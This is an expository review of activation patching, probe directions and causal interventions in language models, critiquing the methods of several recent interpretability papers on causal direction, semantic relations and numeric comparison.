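Swapping, often called activation patching, replaces all or part of an activation vector with its value from another prompt. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used pairs of sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and the same sentence with "yet". The model had to fill the gap with "able" or "unable". They scored each swap by

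$$\frac{z_{\text{swapped}}-z_{\text{original}}}{z_{\text{donor}}-z_{\text{original}}}$$

which is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if it moves the answer all the way to that of the donor, the prompt that supplied the activations. In Llama 3 8B, swaps at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early to middle layers. With swaps at the prompt's last token, the answer flipped only around layer 15. A swap at the wrong token or layer can therefore miss information that the model uses.

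Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing the whole vector at the last token of the last layer always reproduces the donor's output, because the model computes the next word from that vector alone. This would happen in any transformer, so it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

Swapping the whole vector is still a useful reference for swapping along one direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied directions trained to change the model's output. On film reviews, swapping along one such direction moved a small Qwen model's answer three times as far as swapping the whole vector. By the linear approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the swap add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest counteracts it. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the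 full swap instead of maximising its own effect. A difference probe isn't trained on the model's output, but the comparison can still reveal an implausibly large effect.

A swap along one direction can even activate a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. Suppose their activations are $(x,0,x)$ and the output is $2h_2+h_3$. The output is then $x$ and comes entirely from the third unit. Swapping along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with a donor whose input is $x'$ adds $(x'-x)/2$ to each of the first two units. The output rises by $x'-x$, as if the researcher had swapped the third unit. Yet the first unit has no influence on the output, and the second is always zero in normal use. Comparing the result with a swap along a random direction wouldn't expose the problem. The paper's remedy is to drop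 the part of the direction that can't affect the output and swap along what remains. In this example, only the second unit remains, and it is zero for both inputs, so the swap has no effect.

### Causal Tongue-Tie

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) apply these tests to the direction of cause and effect. Their main data are yes-or-no questions about short stories. Some of the stories contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The questions come in pairs, one about whether $c$ causes $e$ and the other about whether $e$ causes $c$. The story and question are in the same prompt, so this is a case of joint encoding.

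Ding and Zhang's interventions test a direction that need not match the probe's weights. The probe is a logistic regression on the last token's vector from a single prompt. They trained it on stories that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 that don't. To get the direction, they subtracted the two vectors in each commonsense pair and found the line along which these differences were largest overall.

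In cross-validation, both questions of a pair stayed in the same fold. As a control, the researchers gave each combination of cause and effect a random label. Control probes averaged 64–69% accuracy, compared with 98–100% for probes trained on the real labels. Some combinations occurred in both training and test data, which helps explain why the control probes beat chance.

The main result is the gap between the probe and the model's own answers on stories that contradict common sense:

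| Model | Probe accuracy | Yes/No accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.969 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.981 | 0.487 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.975 | 0.475 |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but fail to output it, though the two columns may not measure the same thing. The probe's accuracy of 0.994 is impossible with 80 predictions but matches 159 out of 160, so they apparently scored the probe on both versions of every question and the model's answers on only one. A probe could distinguish the versions by whether the two things appear in the same order in the question and the story, without using any information about the right answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question.

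Two further results suggest that the probe depends on wording. Probes trained on one of five phrasings averaged only 67% on the other four. Another set of stories was more carefully controlled and separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On that set, the probe and Qwen2.5 14B's answers were both always right, so there was no gap between them.

The projection experiment used 30 pairs of questions and layer 27 of Qwen2.5 7B. It measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions in each pair. This divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical.

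| What the researchers removed | Change in divergence |
|---|---|
| Direction from commonsense pairs | −96.3% |
| Direction from pairs with made-up words | −31.7% |
| Random direction | +0.7% |
| Linear information about the label (LEACE) | −21.6% |

The 96.3% drop shows that the direction matters for the output, but whether it matters causally is much less clear. The researchers chose the direction because the paired vectors differ most along it, so removing it is bound to make them more alike. The random direction is again a very weak control, so LEACE is the more informative comparison. Using LEACE to remove the linear information about the label left most of the divergence intact, which suggests that the two outputs differ largely for other reasons.

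Changing only the component along the direction had no detectable effect. When Ding and Zhang set it to its average for commonsense stories, accuracy went from 0.500 to 0.512, a difference of one answer in 80. But this was a small change, since the averages for the two kinds of story were only half a standard deviation apart. A larger change gave an accuracy of 0.487. They describe the result as inconclusive because the test couldn't detect differences smaller than about ten percentage points. Replacing the component with its value from the same story's reversed question would have been a more direct test.

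Finally, they took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole layer 27 vector at the last token with one from a donor, a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. This gave the right answer for 24 of the 42, compared with 13 for random donors. But layer 27 is the model's last, so after the swap the model gave the donor's answer. The 24 successes are the cases in which the donor's "yes" or "no" was also right for the new question, so they aren't evidence that the model uses an internal representation of causal direction.

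### Interventions scored by the probe

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (March 2026), Diera and Scherp reported interventions on relations between words. They put pairs like "dog" and "animal" in short sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal", averaged the activations over all tokens, and trained a linear probe to predict the relation. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768.

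In Llama 3.1 8B, the 256 features with the largest probe weights for each relation were injected into unrelated sentence pairs or set to zero in related ones.

| Second word's relation to the first | Net increase in predictions of this relation after injection | Correct predictions lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 66 points | 24% |
| Opposite | 79 points | 62% |
| More general | 69 points | 35% |
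| More specific | 75 points | 41% |

This table shows the probe's predictions, not the model's. If the probe's score is $\sum_j w_j f_j+b$, where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, then setting feature $j$ to zero changes the score by exactly $-w_jf_j$. Because of this arithmetic, removing features chosen for their large weights is likely to have a large effect. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect, but most would have had smaller weights.

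The experiment shows that a small share of the features carries much of the evidence the probe uses, though the effects were much weaker in GPT-2 and Pythia. It did not test whether any later layer of the model uses these features, and Diera and Scherp explicitly make no claim about the model's output. To test that, a researcher would have to pass the altered activations through the remaining layers and ask the model, for instance, whether a beagle is a kind of dog.

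### Directions from inverted maps

In 2023, Chanin and colleagues measured how their directions from inverted linear maps affect the model's output. To make the model place London in France, they edited the vector at the last token of "London" in every layer, subtracting the direction for "located in England" and adding the one for "located in France". They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the original.

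| Method | Llama 2 7B: classification | Llama 2 7B: edits | GPT-J: classification | GPT-J: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted linear map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Linear classifier | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average activation | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The inverted maps probably did better at editing because they are computed from the model's gradients, whereas the classifier is trained only on activations and labels. The poor result for averages is weak evidence against steering with average differences. Chanin and colleagues scaled each average to length 1 before subtracting one from another. If all activations share a large common component, these averages are nearly parallel, so their difference is short and the edit is small. The comparison also lacks a random-direction control.

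Directions from earlier layers were better for editing, while those from later layers were better for classification. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

### A test for separately encoded sentences

When the model reads the two sentences separately, it makes no comparison that an intervention could change. The researcher therefore needs a new prompt in which the comparison affects the answer, such as "The tea is at 60 degrees. The soup is at 70 degrees. Which is hotter?"

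El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, ran a similar test with questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They found a direction that predicted birth years and added it at the last token of the second name. In Llama 3 8B, this changed more answers than adding a random direction did, and the same was true for death years. The advantage was smaller for latitudes, but the model's answers about latitude were already close to chance. The effect occurred only in roughly the first half of the layers. Their score counts any changed answer, so it doesn't show whether a later birth year changed answers in the way it should.

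For the toy heat relation, the researcher can compute $v$, the average difference in activations between hotter and cooler sentences, from the probe's training pairs. If those pairs differ by 20 degrees on average, adding $v$ to the tea sentence's activations should act roughly like heating the tea by 20 degrees. The tea sentence should come first in the prompt, so that its activations are the same as when the model reads it alone. To test the soup sentence, the researcher can reverse the order.

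If the model compares the two sentences on this scale, the results should be as follows.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Add $v$ to the tea, with the soup at 70 degrees | The answer changes from soup to tea |
| Add $v$ to the tea, with the soup at 90 degrees | The answer stays soup |
| Add $v$ to the tea and ask which is cooler, with the soup at 70 degrees | The answer changes from tea to soup |
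| Add $v$ to both sentences | Little change |
| Add $v$ to the tea and ask which drink the text mentions first | No change |
| Add random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text | No consistent shift |

Asking which drink is cooler tests whether a change along the probe's direction $v$ simply makes the model more likely to say "tea". Adding $v$ to both sentences tests whether the answer depends on the difference between them. The researcher can also swap in the component along $v$ from "The tea is at 95 degrees". Replacing that component with its average in both sentences should reduce accuracy if the model depends on it.

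The intervention also has to reach the right tokens before the model makes the comparison. When the model processes the question, it can use the activations at the word "60" directly, so changing the activations at the end of the sentence may have no effect even if the model uses the same direction elsewhere. The researcher should therefore repeat the test at the temperature word, with a direction computed from activations at that token.

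Whether an intervention works can depend on the layer and token position where it is made. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. By layer 13, the model represents the size of the first number along a single direction at that number's position. An attention head in layer 14 then copies the size to the second number's position, so changing the first number's activations after the copy would come too late to affect this mechanism. The copied value lies along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for the second number, so the model doesn't compute the difference by subtracting two values on a shared axis. Swapping values along these directions changed the model's answer.

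A negative result may also mean that the model compares the sentences in some other way. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. When the lengths were nearly equal, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3 4B's preferences. Two cues, which length had the larger number and which had the larger unit, together explained 76%. Changing the activations that represent these cues also shifted the answers. If a model compares temperatures the same way, a probe might find an accurate temperature scale across Celsius and Fahrenheit that the model makes little use of in its comparisons.
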